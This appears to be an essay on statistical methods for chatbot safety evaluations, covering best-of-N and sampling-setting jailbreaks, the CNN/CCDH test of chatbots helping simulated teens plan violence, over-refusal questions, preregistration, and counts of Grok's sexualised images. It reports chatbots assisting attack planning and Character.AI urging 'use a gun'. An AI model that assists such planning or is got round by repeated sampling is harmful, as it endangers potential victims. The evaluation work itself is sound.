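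The type of account can determine which product evaluators test. Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026) relays a report by the Canadian broadcaster CTV that OpenAI had launched a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and sexual chats. A tester who registers as a 14-year-old may get that version, while typing "I am 14" into an adult's account may only test how the adult version responds to that statement. Paid and free accounts can also use different models.

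A classifier that reads a chatbot's answers can't detect when a safeguard that acts outside those answers fails. In the test that Newsroom America describes, the researchers also checked OpenAI's promise to notify parents when a child seems to be in crisis, and the system failed to notify them in almost all cases.

Evaluators need to record the product version, the test dates and the country. When they compare products, they should test them on the same days. A result applies only to the languages tested, since a chatbot that refuses a request in English may comply in Zulu.

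Tests that use conversations with several turns need a rule for which answers count. Suppose a tester asks two innocent questions and then two dangerous ones, and the chatbot answers all four. The share of harmful answers is 50% if every answer counts and 100% if only the last two do. Both figures are correct, so the report has to state which answers were counted.

Suspended accounts also lead to missing data. Suppose evaluators plan to send 1,000 prompts from one account, but the company suspends it after 600, when the chatbot has given 12 harmful answers. The rate is 2% of the answers received and 1.2% of the prompts planned. The lower figure is fair for one persistent user, because the suspension would have stopped that user too. If the last 400 answers are missing because of a technical fault instead, the rate for the whole list could be anywhere from 1.2% to 41.2%. Evaluators should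 also send the prompts in random order. If they start with the mild ones, a suspension will cut off the worst ones, and the rate among the answers received will be too low.

Opening a new account for every prompt fills gaps in the data but removes one safeguard, account bans, from the test. CCDH mentions that OpenAI banned a user's account without alerting the police, and that the user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, months later. A test that asks a few questions from a new account can't measure how well a company enforces its rules over time.

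### Prompts from real use and prompts written to provoke

The choice of prompts can matter more than any of these conditions. Newsroom America reports that a group it calls the Center for Countering Digital Harm (probably a misprint for CCDH) found that 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful. The figure was 82% when the testers used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. Neither figure estimates how often children who use ChatGPT get a harmful answer.

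To estimate the overall rate of harmful answers, the evaluators would need to know how common such prompts are in real use. If one message in 1,000 resembled the group's ordinary test prompts, and ChatGPT failed on 41% of those, they would add 0.041 percentage points to the overall rate. On a service with 100 million messages a day, that would be 41,000 harmful answers daily. A company can fairly emphasise the percentage and a critic the daily count, but calculating either requires data on real use.

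Outside researchers can ask users to donate their conversations, but people may leave out the embarrassing or alarming ones, which probably matter most here. Prompts written to provoke unsafe responses are still better for finding weaknesses, because nearly all of a random sample of ordinary use would be harmless requests, such as homework help and recipes. Results from provocative prompts and ordinary use should be kept separate, because an average of the two wouldn't represent any group of users.

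### Why repeated answers add little information

Evaluators often send each prompt several times, then calculate the margin of error as if every answer were independent. But answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. A chatbot may refuse one request every time and comply with another every time, so evaluators learn much less from the twentieth answer to a prompt than from the first answer to a new one.

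The usual way to allow for this is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike answers to the same prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they are always the same.

Suppose a study sends 50 prompts 20 times each and finds 100 harmful answers among the 1,000. The rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 12% if the answers are treated as independent. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt (ρ) is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 95 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 4% to 16%.

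If the evaluators had sent 500 prompts twice each, with the same ρ, the design effect would have been 1.5 and the interval about 7.7% to 12.3%. For a fixed budget, new prompts narrow the interval more than extra repeats do, though a few repeats are useful for estimating ρ. Prompts made from one template also form a cluster, so fifty copies of a question that differ only in the city name are much closer to one independent prompt than to fifty.

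Evaluators who don't want to estimate ρ can calculate the share of harmful answers for each prompt and treat those shares as the data. They can also bootstrap by resampling whole prompts with all their answers.

### Counting any success in many tries

Other studies send each prompt many times and count the prompt as a failure if the classifier flags any answer as harmful. This is the right quantity to measure for a claim about what a determined user can eventually get, but it magnifies the effect of the classifier's false positives, since one is enough to fail a prompt.

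A classifier with a 1% false positive rate can flag outputs from a system that never produces anything harmful. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in N tries is 1 − 0.99ᴺ.

| Tries per prompt | Prompts that appear to fail |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 392 | 98% |

A harmless system therefore appears to fail on 39.5% of prompts after 50 tries. The errors are probably not independent, though, because a classifier that misreads one answer to a prompt is likely to misread similar ones. If all the false flags fell on the same few prompts, only 1% would appear to fail. The actual rate is somewhere between 1% and 39.5%, and the evaluators can't tell where without reading the flagged answers. With 100 prompts and 50 tries each, there would be about 50 false flags among the 5,000 answers, and one person could read them in an afternoon.

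Even with a perfect classifier, a success rate over many tries can't be compared with a success rate over one. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that made this comparison. The study proposed an attack that only changes the settings controlling how a model picks its words. For each prompt, it collected 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. It reported success on 89% of prompts, against 31% for an established attack that adds a nonsensical string to the prompt. The established attack got only one response per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries.

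Chouldechova and colleagues ran the same 100 prompts on two sizes of the Llama 2 chat model to separate the effect of the sampling settings from the effect of repetition. They collected 49 responses to each prompt under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose markedly as the settings became more random.

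A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose that at a low temperature the model always complies with 20 of 100 prompts and never with the other 80. The success rate is then 20%, whether each prompt is tried once or 49 times. At a high temperature, the model complies with the first 20 prompts 60% of the time and with the other 80 prompts 10% of the time. The single-try rate is still 20%, but over 49 tries more than 99% of the prompts succeed at least once. In the real experiment, many prompts also became less likely to succeed on any one try, while prompts that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of succeeding.

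Repetition is therefore a baseline too. Chouldechova and colleagues also took the 160 prompts from a large comparison of 17 attacks and sent each one unaltered to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times at a very high temperature. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In the original comparison, which allowed about 50 tries, the best attack scored 88% on this model and most of the others scored less than 60%. The two studies used different classifiers, so the 5-point gap means little. Many of the prompts also asked for things that companies permit, so 83% isn't a rate of harm. But if an elaborate attack succeeds no more often than asking 50 times, its score is little evidence that the attack itself works.

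### The ten-chatbot test by CNN and CCDH

In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published a test of how ten chatbots responded to users who seemed to be planning violence. CCDH announced that eight of the ten were "regularly willing to assist" such users. The test predates the companies' latest models, but its design is useful for showing what each baseline adds.

The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* dates the test to November and December 2025 and describes 18 scenarios, nine in the United States and nine in Ireland. The scenarios included school shootings, stabbings, political assassinations and bombings. The researchers used accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Each conversation had four questions, according to *Investigație CNN* by the Romanian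 broadcaster Antena 3. The first suggested a troubled state of mind, and the second asked about past attacks. The researchers counted only the answers to the last two, which asked about targets and weapons.

Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports a total of 720 outputs, with each combination tried twice. Each chatbot therefore gave 72 answers, from two tries at two scored questions in each of 18 scenarios.

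The researchers sorted the answers into three groups, which Voronoi's *Research* lists as assisted, refused and not actionable. "Assisted" answers gave actionable information that could support violence. Neither CCDH's online summary nor Gizmodo's article specifies who sorted the answers, whether two people read each one, or whether they knew which chatbot had written it. Hiding the chatbot's identity would have been difficult, since Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, answered as a character from a Japanese comic.

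The chatbots differed widely. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a post on the blog Collecting My Thoughts that copies the key findings, gives the refusal rates for the two most cautious chatbots. Its figure for Claude matches Gizmodo's count of 49 refusals in 72.

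| Chatbot | Result | Answers out of 72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% | 72 |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% | 70 |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in 54% | 39 |
| Claude | Refused in 68% | 49 |

The difference between Perplexity and Claude is too large to be luck, even allowing for clustering by scenario. Each scenario had four scored answers, so Claude's 49 refusals came from at least 13 of the 18 scenarios, while Perplexity refused in none. If the two chatbots were equally cautious, the chance of at least 13 scenarios all differing in the same direction would be below 1 in 4,000.

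My AI's place among the safer chatbots is much less certain. If its 72 answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval for its refusal rate is about 43% to 66%. If answers within a scenario have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the interval widens to about 36% to 72%. With a second set of 18 scenarios, the headline could easily have been "nine in ten".

The researchers included one useful matched comparison. Some scenarios targeted the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and the researchers also asked about the Republican senator Ted Cruz. NDTV's *Major AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan School Shootings, Bombings* reports that the results were similar, so the politician's party doesn't explain why the chatbots helped.

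I would most want to compare these results with a run that asks the same final questions without the alarming ones before them. Gizmodo's example ends with a request for a map of a high school and a question about where to buy a gun near Ashburn, Virginia. Many harmless people ask such things. If Claude also refused them 68% of the time with no sign of violent intent, the refusals would reflect overcaution rather than an ability to detect that intent. There is some evidence against this, but it comes from a single answer. When asked about knives in Dublin, Claude refused and cited the earlier questions about revenge, school stabbings and a particular school. Neither CCDH's summary nor Gizmodo's article mentions a run without such earlier questions.

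A web search would have been a useful baseline for another claim. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told reporters that a user can move "within minutes" from a vague impulse to a detailed plan. Much of the information was easy to find elsewhere. For example, one chatbot gave the addresses of Schumer's offices, which any search engine returns. The test is good evidence that most of the chatbots ignored obvious warning signs, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up or improve planning.

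The findings on Character.AI don't depend on any of these baselines. The Indian Express reports that Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases and also helped with the planning in six of them. It advised one user to "use a gun" on the chief executive of a health insurance company and, according to Gizmodo, announced only afterwards that a content filter had been triggered. The late filter doesn't make the answer safe, because the user had already seen the advice. The researchers' choice of character may have affected how often Character.AI encouraged violence, so seven cases in 72 is not a rate for Character.AI as a whole.

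Several companies replied that their products had changed since the test. MobileSyrup reports that Meta had put a fix in place and that Microsoft credited new safety features with improving Copilot's answers. Google and OpenAI told reporters that they had already moved to new models. The results describe the products at the end of 2025, so the replies don't contradict them, but they do undercut any claim about how the products behave now, including favourable ones. NDTV notes that the researchers weren't sure how Claude would behave if they tested it again.

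CCDH went further and concluded that the guardrails exist and that most companies choose not to use them. Claude, a commercial product, refused most of these requests, which supports the first claim, but the comparison can't show why the other products didn't. Their developers may have been careless, or they may have judged that the added safety didn't justify refusing ordinary questions about maps and knives.

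Repeating the test could settle whether the fixes work. It would need the original 18 scenarios and about as many new ones, because a company may have trained its chatbot on the published examples. If the researchers ran every scenario twice with the set-up questions and twice without them, they would have 288 scored answers per chatbot. A drop in assistance on the old scenarios alone would suggest that the company had fixed only the published examples. If refusals rose just as much without the set-up questions, the chatbot would have become more reluctant to discuss maps and weapons in general.

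## From an exploratory result to a confirmed one

A repeat of CCDH's test on new scenarios could confirm the first result only if the researchers decided beforehand what to count. Otherwise, they could search the new answers until some comparison supported that result.

An exploratory result comes from an analysis that researchers shaped while looking at the data. A confirmatory test uses new data, and researchers fix the hypothesis and analysis before seeing any of it. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes the difference as one of flexibility, which confirmatory research deliberately restricts.

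A result is exploratory if it came from searching the data rather than testing a prediction, regardless of the study's size or whether it is finished. A group that searches ten million outputs for whatever looks worst has an exploratory result, however polished its final report, while a test of one prediction on 200 fresh outputs is confirmatory, though its interval will be wide. *Position* (2024) argues that most experiments in machine learning are treated as confirmatory when they are really exploratory.

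### Choices made after seeing the data

Each choice in this table is defensible, and each can raise the share of outputs that a study reports as harmful.

| Choice | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Classifier | Switch to one that flags more |
| Classifier's prompt | Add "if in doubt, label the answer harmful" |
| Threshold | Lower it from 0.5 to 0.3 |
| Harm categories | Put the worst category in the headline |
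| Exclusions | Leave refusals out of the denominator |
| Prompts reported | Drop a batch of questions that produced nothing |

Excluding refusals can, by itself, greatly change the reported rate of harmful answers. If a chatbot refuses 600 of 1,000 requests and gives 20 harmful answers, the rate is 2% with refusals included and 5% without them. A company could get a more flattering number from the same outputs by including refusals.

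A group choosing among four classifiers, three prompts, three thresholds and two exclusion rules has 72 possible analyses before it picks a category. If it keeps adjusting the analysis while the result looks wrong and stops when it looks right, the published number will be biased towards what the group expected, even if it doesn't try every analysis or intend to deceive anyone.

Researchers can easily run many versions of an AI experiment and report only the favourable results, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) makes this point and reports 2,430 simulated versions of one experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on choices such as the model, the prompt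 and the treatment of outliers. A researcher could have reported agreement across three models from different companies and still have picked those three from many whose results disagreed.

### Thirteen categories and one false finding

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If a classifier has 13 harm categories, as OpenAI's moderation service does, and a group tests two equally safe chatbots on each, the chance of at least one false finding is

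1 − 0.95¹³ = 0.49

or 49%, assuming that the tests are independent. Real categories overlap (violence and graphic violence, for instance), which usually lowers the figure. Comparing all pairs of ten chatbots on 13 categories would take 585 tests, and about 29 of them would report a false difference on average.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 13 categories, each test has to reach the 0.38% level. Suppose a classifier flags 16 of chatbot A's 1,000 answers for self-harm and 5 of chatbot B's. The p-value is about 0.016, which is significant for a single planned test but not for the most striking of 13. With the correction, the group would need about 77% more outputs to keep the same chance of detecting a real difference. Applying the correction also requires knowing how many tests were run, so readers can't use it on a study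 that doesn't disclose its discarded analyses.

Picking the worst category also exaggerates its rate. If a classifier flags 1% of outputs for each of 13 categories over the long run, the highest category in a sample of 1,000 outputs will typically have about 15 or 16 flags by chance. A fresh sample would have about 10 in the same category, so a company that changed nothing could claim to have reduced the problem by about a third.

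### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how far such choices can change a study's conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, including three tasks on hate speech. Eighteen language models, given five to seven prompts for each task, produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on a model's labels. They counted the result from the model's labels as wrong if the two regressions disagreed on whether there was a significant difference, or on its direction.

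For 94.4% of hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination failed to show it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. A typical task had up to 90 combinations, and trying more can only raise these shares. But even with only the seven best models, the shares were 69.7% for differences absent from the human labels and 68.1% for missed differences.

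A researcher who chose one reasonable combination at random, with no wish to cheat, would also often be wrong. The average risk of a wrong conclusion was 31% with the best models and 50% with the smallest, compared with about 53% for random labels. (These averages give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference.) In one task, even some highly accurate combinations, with an F1 of 0.93, led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

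The 31% probably overstates how often the labels were badly misleading. Baumann and colleagues compared the two estimates directly and found a significant difference in only 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions. In the others, the model's labels may have pushed a borderline result across the 5% significance threshold. The strongest model tested was GPT-4o, which is now old, and none of the tasks involved a chatbot's outputs. Still, the study is good evidence that one classifier with one prompt is a weak basis for a claim about a small difference.

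Human labels helped most in preventing researchers from finding differences that did not exist. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Baumann and colleagues also recommend registering the combinations in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

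### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means publicly committing to a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. It is standard for clinical trials and increasingly common in psychology, and several proposals from 2026 would extend it to AI. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers report the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, and the rules for excluding outputs and handling refusals. If a model scores the responses, they also report that model's version and prompt. They must disclose their pilot tests too, because someone who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that gave the expected answer.

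A plan can allow for changes if it sets the rule in advance, for example "if the first 500 answers contain fewer than five harmful ones, we will collect 2,000 more". *PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues that outside evaluators can use, also permits unplanned changes if the evaluators document and justify them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme, records whether a public or time-stamped plan existed before the evaluators built the test. In a study of a content-generation system, *Aegix Pulse* (2026), the researchers applied some of these rules. They fixed the dataset, the scoring and the stopping rules, kept all failed attempts, and ruled out presenting data as independent confirmation after tuning the system on it.

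Some economists object that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to require it, since expense no longer limits how many analyses a researcher can try. But when experiments are this cheap and quick, a dishonest group can run everything first, then register the analysis it likes. Vaccaro's template makes researchers attest that they haven't started collecting data, which discourages lying but can't prevent it.

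*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stricter safeguard for studies that use a language model to label data. Researchers register their procedure, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which they can't have tried in advance. Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text in 100 peer reviews from 2020. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days of meals had fewer calories. When a procedure produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the meals. In their own preregistered test, the false effect disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

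These percentages depend on a very low threshold for counting an effect. In the meal task, a model only had to choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, which a fair coin would do about 31% of the time. A conventional 5% test would have required at least 59. In the published results, 24% of all usable combinations of model and procedure reached the threshold, compared with 27% of those that had already reached it on the previous model. Tuning on one model therefore gave almost no advantage on the next, which supports the method, but a false positive rate of 27% is still far too high. In the review task, tuned procedures kept some advantage, with 26% reaching the threshold compared with 12% overall.

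A study of a commercial product can instead collect new outputs after registering its plan. The researchers could still have secretly tried the same prompts beforehand, so they should register a large pool of prompts and then choose among them with a random number that nobody knew at registration, such as the result of a later lottery.

### Six steps to a confirmed result

Suppose the group with 16 self-harm flags for chatbot A and 5 for chatbot B wants to claim publicly that A is worse.

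1. It freezes the classifier, the threshold and the definition of harm, including the classifier's prompt and the instructions for labellers.
2. It writes down the claim and the result that would refute it. Here the claim is that A gives harmful self-harm answers more often than B. If the 95% interval for the difference lies wholly below half a percentage point, the group will drop the claim, because any difference is too small to matter. Otherwise it will publish the claim if the interval lies wholly above zero, and call the result unresolved if it doesn't.
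3. It draws fresh outputs, using new prompts from the same pool. If the true difference is as large as the first sample suggests, about 1,350 answers from each chatbot would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If it is half as large, which is quite possible for the most striking of 13 categories, the group needs about 4,000 from each. (Both figures assume correct labels and one answer per prompt.)
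4. People label the outputs without knowing which chatbot wrote them, what the classifier decided, or which result the group expects.
5. The group reports every analysis in the plan, including those that found nothing, and lists any departures from it. It can add unplanned findings if it labels them exploratory.
6. Someone outside the group reruns the study. Rerunning the scripts on the saved outputs catches programming errors. Collecting new outputs also tests whether the result holds beyond the original sample.

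Blind labelling matters as much as fresh data, because a new sample will reproduce any false difference caused by the classifier's errors, and a larger sample will make that difference look more certain.

Publishing code doesn't replace a plan because, as Vaccaro notes, it lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't reveal analyses that the researchers tried and abandoned. If a group publishes its plan early, though, the company could train its chatbot on the listed prompts. The group can avoid this by depositing a time-stamped plan privately and releasing it with the results.

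### When the harm is urgent

Many campaigners and journalists would say that urgent harms can't wait for a second study. If a chatbot is encouraging teenagers to hurt themselves, every week of delay may harm someone, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the study is finished. A false alarm does some damage to the company's reputation, which the company can defend with its own far better data, but silence may do much more harm to users.

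The usual reply is that a group can publish a verified example immediately, if it presents it only as an example, but cannot yet publish a rate or a ranking. Whether the system produced a given output doesn't depend on how anyone found it, while a rate or a ranking depends on every choice the group made during the study. The reply also fits the many safety tests that, as Carro and colleagues explain, look for worst cases.

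Confirmation is also often faster than the objection implies. Thomas and colleagues' method requires waiting for a new model, and they calculated that the wait would have averaged 14.5 days. A group that collects its own outputs doesn't have to wait. It can split the prompts at random before looking at any answers, explore one half, write its plan, and test the claim on the other half that same week. This protects against claims tuned to the first half, but not against faults in how the group collected the data, which both halves share. If the group fixed its analysis before the first study, that study may already be confirmatory.

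The reply is harder to defend when the group picked its examples from thousands of outputs. Suppose it collects 50,000 answers from a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000. It will find about five, and it can publish the worst three. All three are real, but readers would see the same three examples if the chatbot gave a dangerous answer once in 10. Nearly any widely used chatbot will produce something terrible in a large enough search, so finding an example may depend more on the size of the search than on how safe the product is.

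Examples can also imply a false ranking. If the group searches 50,000 of A's answers and 500 of B's, and both systems fail once in 10,000 answers, it will probably find several examples from A and none from B. Publishing only A's examples would suggest to readers that A is worse, even if the text never mentions B.

Searching thousands of outputs also increases the risk that an example is wrong. If the classifier flags 1,000 harmless answers and a reviewer mistakenly accepts 1% of them, the group has ten false examples and its five real ones. The most shocking example may be false, perhaps because the reviewer missed an earlier message showing that the user was writing a novel. A second person with the relevant expertise should check each example in its full context before publication.

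The reply still holds if the group publishes the size of the search along with the examples: "We found five such answers among 50,000, using prompts written to provoke them, and these are the worst three." The group should avoid words like "regularly" and say how often the same prompt produced a similar answer when repeated. One verified case of working instructions for a nerve agent justifies publishing the finding immediately, though not the instructions, and the group should tell the company first, whereas one rude or tasteless reply in 50,000 hardly justifies publicity. A rapid report such as the one AI Forensics published on Grok can therefore be justified before anyone has confirmed a rate, but any percentage in it needs as much scrutiny as one in a slower study.

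## Three counts of sexualised images made by Grok

AI Forensics published the first of the three counts, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), on January 5, while Grok was still producing such images. The New York Times and CCDH published larger counts on January 22.

All three groups counted pictures that Grok posted publicly on X from its own account, @Grok. Users could tag the account under someone's photo and ask for a change, and @Grok would reply with the altered picture. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the surge in image posts to December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

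### How each group counted

Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, describes the method behind AI Forensics' figures. On January 2, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that @Grok had posted since December 25 at the request of about 8,500 users. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then answered five questions about each image: whether it showed a person, the person's apparent gender and age, whether the person wore minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini, and whether it showed a recognisable public figure. The model found a person in 94% of the images and minimal attire in 55% of those. (The headline figure of 53% of all images is slightly higher than these two numbers imply.)

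Bouchaud also examined 100 images by hand and reports that the results confirmed the fractions. With 100 images, the 95% interval around 55% runs from about 45% to 65%, so this check would have revealed a large error but not one of five points. The fractions can also match when the classifier mislabels images, since ten false flags and ten misses cancel out.

The New York Times ran two models on 525,000 images from January 1 to 7. One identified images containing women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. The article links to Grounding DINO, a model that finds described objects in pictures, and to OpenAI's moderation service. Reporters checked a selection by hand, but the article doesn't say how many images they checked or how many errors they found. If they checked only flagged images, they could estimate precision but not sensitivity.

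The Times estimated that at least 41% of the posts contained sexualised images of women. It applied this share to all 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, which gives 1.8 million. Whether 1.8 million is a minimum therefore also depends on two days of posts that the models did not analyse. If those days produced an average number of images but only 20% were sexualised, the total would be about 1.6 million.

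CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had publicly posted, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). An OpenAI model scored how likely each image was to be sexualised, to be photorealistic and to show a minor, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4.1-mini and reports an F1 of 95%. CCDH's results table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample and a scaled-up estimate of 3,002,712 on X.

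A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*) that the estimates came from a "manually reviewed, representative sample". That overstates the manual review described by The Star and Red Hot Cyber. They report that people reviewed only the images the model had flagged as showing children, so the figure of 12,995 relies on the model's labels.

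| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images classified | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, drawn at random |
| Dates of those images | December 25 to January 1 | January 1 to 7 | December 29 to January 8 |
| What counted | A person in minimal attire | A sexual image containing a woman | A photorealistic sexualised image of anyone |
| Human check | 100 images | A selection of unstated size | Images flagged as likely children |
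| Share | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total on X | None | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Press accounts disagree on when CCDH's period ended. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives January 9, while The Star and Conger and colleagues both give January 8. The earlier date fits CCDH's arithmetic better, because its average of 190 sexualised images a minute assumes 11 days, the number from December 29 to January 8 inclusive. The extra day would hardly change the total, but it would matter to anyone using the count as a measure of Grok's output before X began restricting image generation on January 8.

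### Why the shares differ

CCDH counted men, women and children, whereas the Times counted only women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire presented as women, which allows a rough adjustment. Taking 81% of CCDH's 65% gives about 53% for women alone, so the difference in who was counted may explain half of the 24-point gap between CCDH and the Times. The same adjustment reduces Bouchaud's own 53% to 43%, almost the same as the Times's 41%. That match may be partly luck, since Bouchaud and the Times used different dates and definitions.

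CCDH's definition, which Engadget quotes, covers photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids, so an ordinary beach photo qualifies. The Times gives no written definition for its count, so a bikini picture qualified only if the model judged it sexual. Bouchaud's question about minimal attire would also include the beach photo but leave out a fully clothed person in a sexual pose. The question wasn't limited to photorealistic images, so a cartoon in a bikini could count for AI Forensics but not for CCDH.

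The effect of the dates is harder to work out. At the average rates in the Times's data, @Grok posted about 210,000 images from December 25 to 30 and nearly a million in the following two days. More than 80% of Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from the first two days of the surge if they were a proportional sample, but only a quarter did if the collection took equal numbers from each day. Bouchaud says the collection used no content filter and was not exhaustive, which is consistent with either method. The 53% could therefore apply mostly to the surge or mostly to the days before it.

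A fourth count shows that even studies of the same account may differ in their sampling frame, the set of images from which a study can draw. The researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reports that Oh put the sexualised share at 85%. If both figures describe the same day, @Grok posted about 7,900 images an hour in total. The Times's total implies an average of about 20,000. Oh may have picked a day with unusually few posts, but it seems more likely that her collection missed many posts or that the two totals count different things.

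None of these counts covers images made on Grok's own website and app. The Star quotes Musk as claiming that users generated 5.5 billion images in 30 days with Grok's text-to-image feature. The claim is promotional and covers a slightly later period, but at that pace CCDH's 4.6 million images would be about 0.2% of those made in 11 days. CCDH's 65% applies only to images @Grok posted publicly, and the share among private images could be much higher or lower.

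### What an F1 of 95% leaves open

An F1 score does not reveal whether a classifier makes more false flags or more misses, but it does limit the true rate. Let *f* be the flag rate, π the true rate, and *t* the share of all images that the classifier flags correctly. Then

F1 = 2*t* / (*f* + π)

At one extreme, every flag is correct, so *t* = *f* and all the errors are misses. The true rate is then at its highest:

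π = *f* × (2 − F1) / F1 = 0.65 × 1.05 / 0.95 = 72%

At the other extreme, the classifier misses nothing, so *t* = π and all the errors are false flags. The true rate is then at its lowest:

π = *f* × F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.65 × 0.95 / 1.05 = 59%

With CCDH's total of about 4.62 million images, this range corresponds to 2.7 to 3.3 million sexualised images. Sampling error adds only about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images, either way. A larger sample would barely have reduced the uncertainty, but a few hundred human labels could have reduced it considerably.

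The range applies only if CCDH measured the F1 on material like its sample. On a test set in which 90% of the images were sexualised, a program that flagged everything would also have an F1 of about 95%. The model made three judgements about each image, but Red Hot Cyber reports a single score without specifying which judgement it describes.

Even so, a rate this high is hard to attribute to classifier error alone. For the true rate to be as low as 30%, the classifier would have to wrongly flag half of the images that weren't sexualised.

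### From 101 images to 23,338

CCDH's estimate of sexualised images of children is based on a much smaller count. Its reviewers confirmed 101 such images in the sample, or 0.5%. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, which gives the published estimate of 23,338. The 95% interval for sampling error on a count of 101 is about 82 to 123, so the total could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. That is a margin of about 20%, compared with 1% for all sexualised images.

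Without human review, the count of sexualised images of children would have been nearly useless. If the classifier had wrongly flagged 1% of the 20,000 images, it would have produced about 200 false flags, twice the number of confirmed images. The confirmed count of 101 is conservative because CCDH's reviewers kept an image only if the person clearly appeared to be under 18, which would have excluded many older teenagers.

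Age is especially hard for a classifier to judge here. Bouchaud reports that the women in the AI Forensics sample had a median apparent age of 22.5. With so many faces that look just over 18, a model that guessed ages a few years too low would misclassify many adults as minors. Gemini put the apparent age at 18 or under in 2% of the images, or about 400. That group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and children in ordinary clothes.

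Bouchaud reviewed all 400 images in the group by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire. The other 370 weren't necessarily misclassified, because the classifier had assessed only age. But a reader who saw the headline figures of 53% and 2% might multiply them and expect about 210 such images, seven times as many as the review found.

Thirty in 20,000 is 0.15%, less than a third of CCDH's share. Chance can't explain a difference that large between two samples of this size. CCDH's definition was broader in some respects, its period covered more of the surge, and either classifier may have missed images the other would have caught. The 30 images don't show 30 different children, because several of the requests Bouchaud quotes were replies to a single original post.

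Neither review measured how many images of children the classifier had missed, because people checked only the images it had flagged. Suppose CCDH's reviewers had also checked 1,000 unflagged images and found no sexualised images of children. By the rule of three, there could still be up to about 60 in the rest of the sample, or nearly 14,000 on X. Lowering that limit to ten in the sample would require checking about 6,000 unflagged images and again finding none. Reviewers may be reluctant to check that many because of the law on child abuse images, and Red Hot Cyber reports that CCDH's team took precautions to avoid accessing such material.

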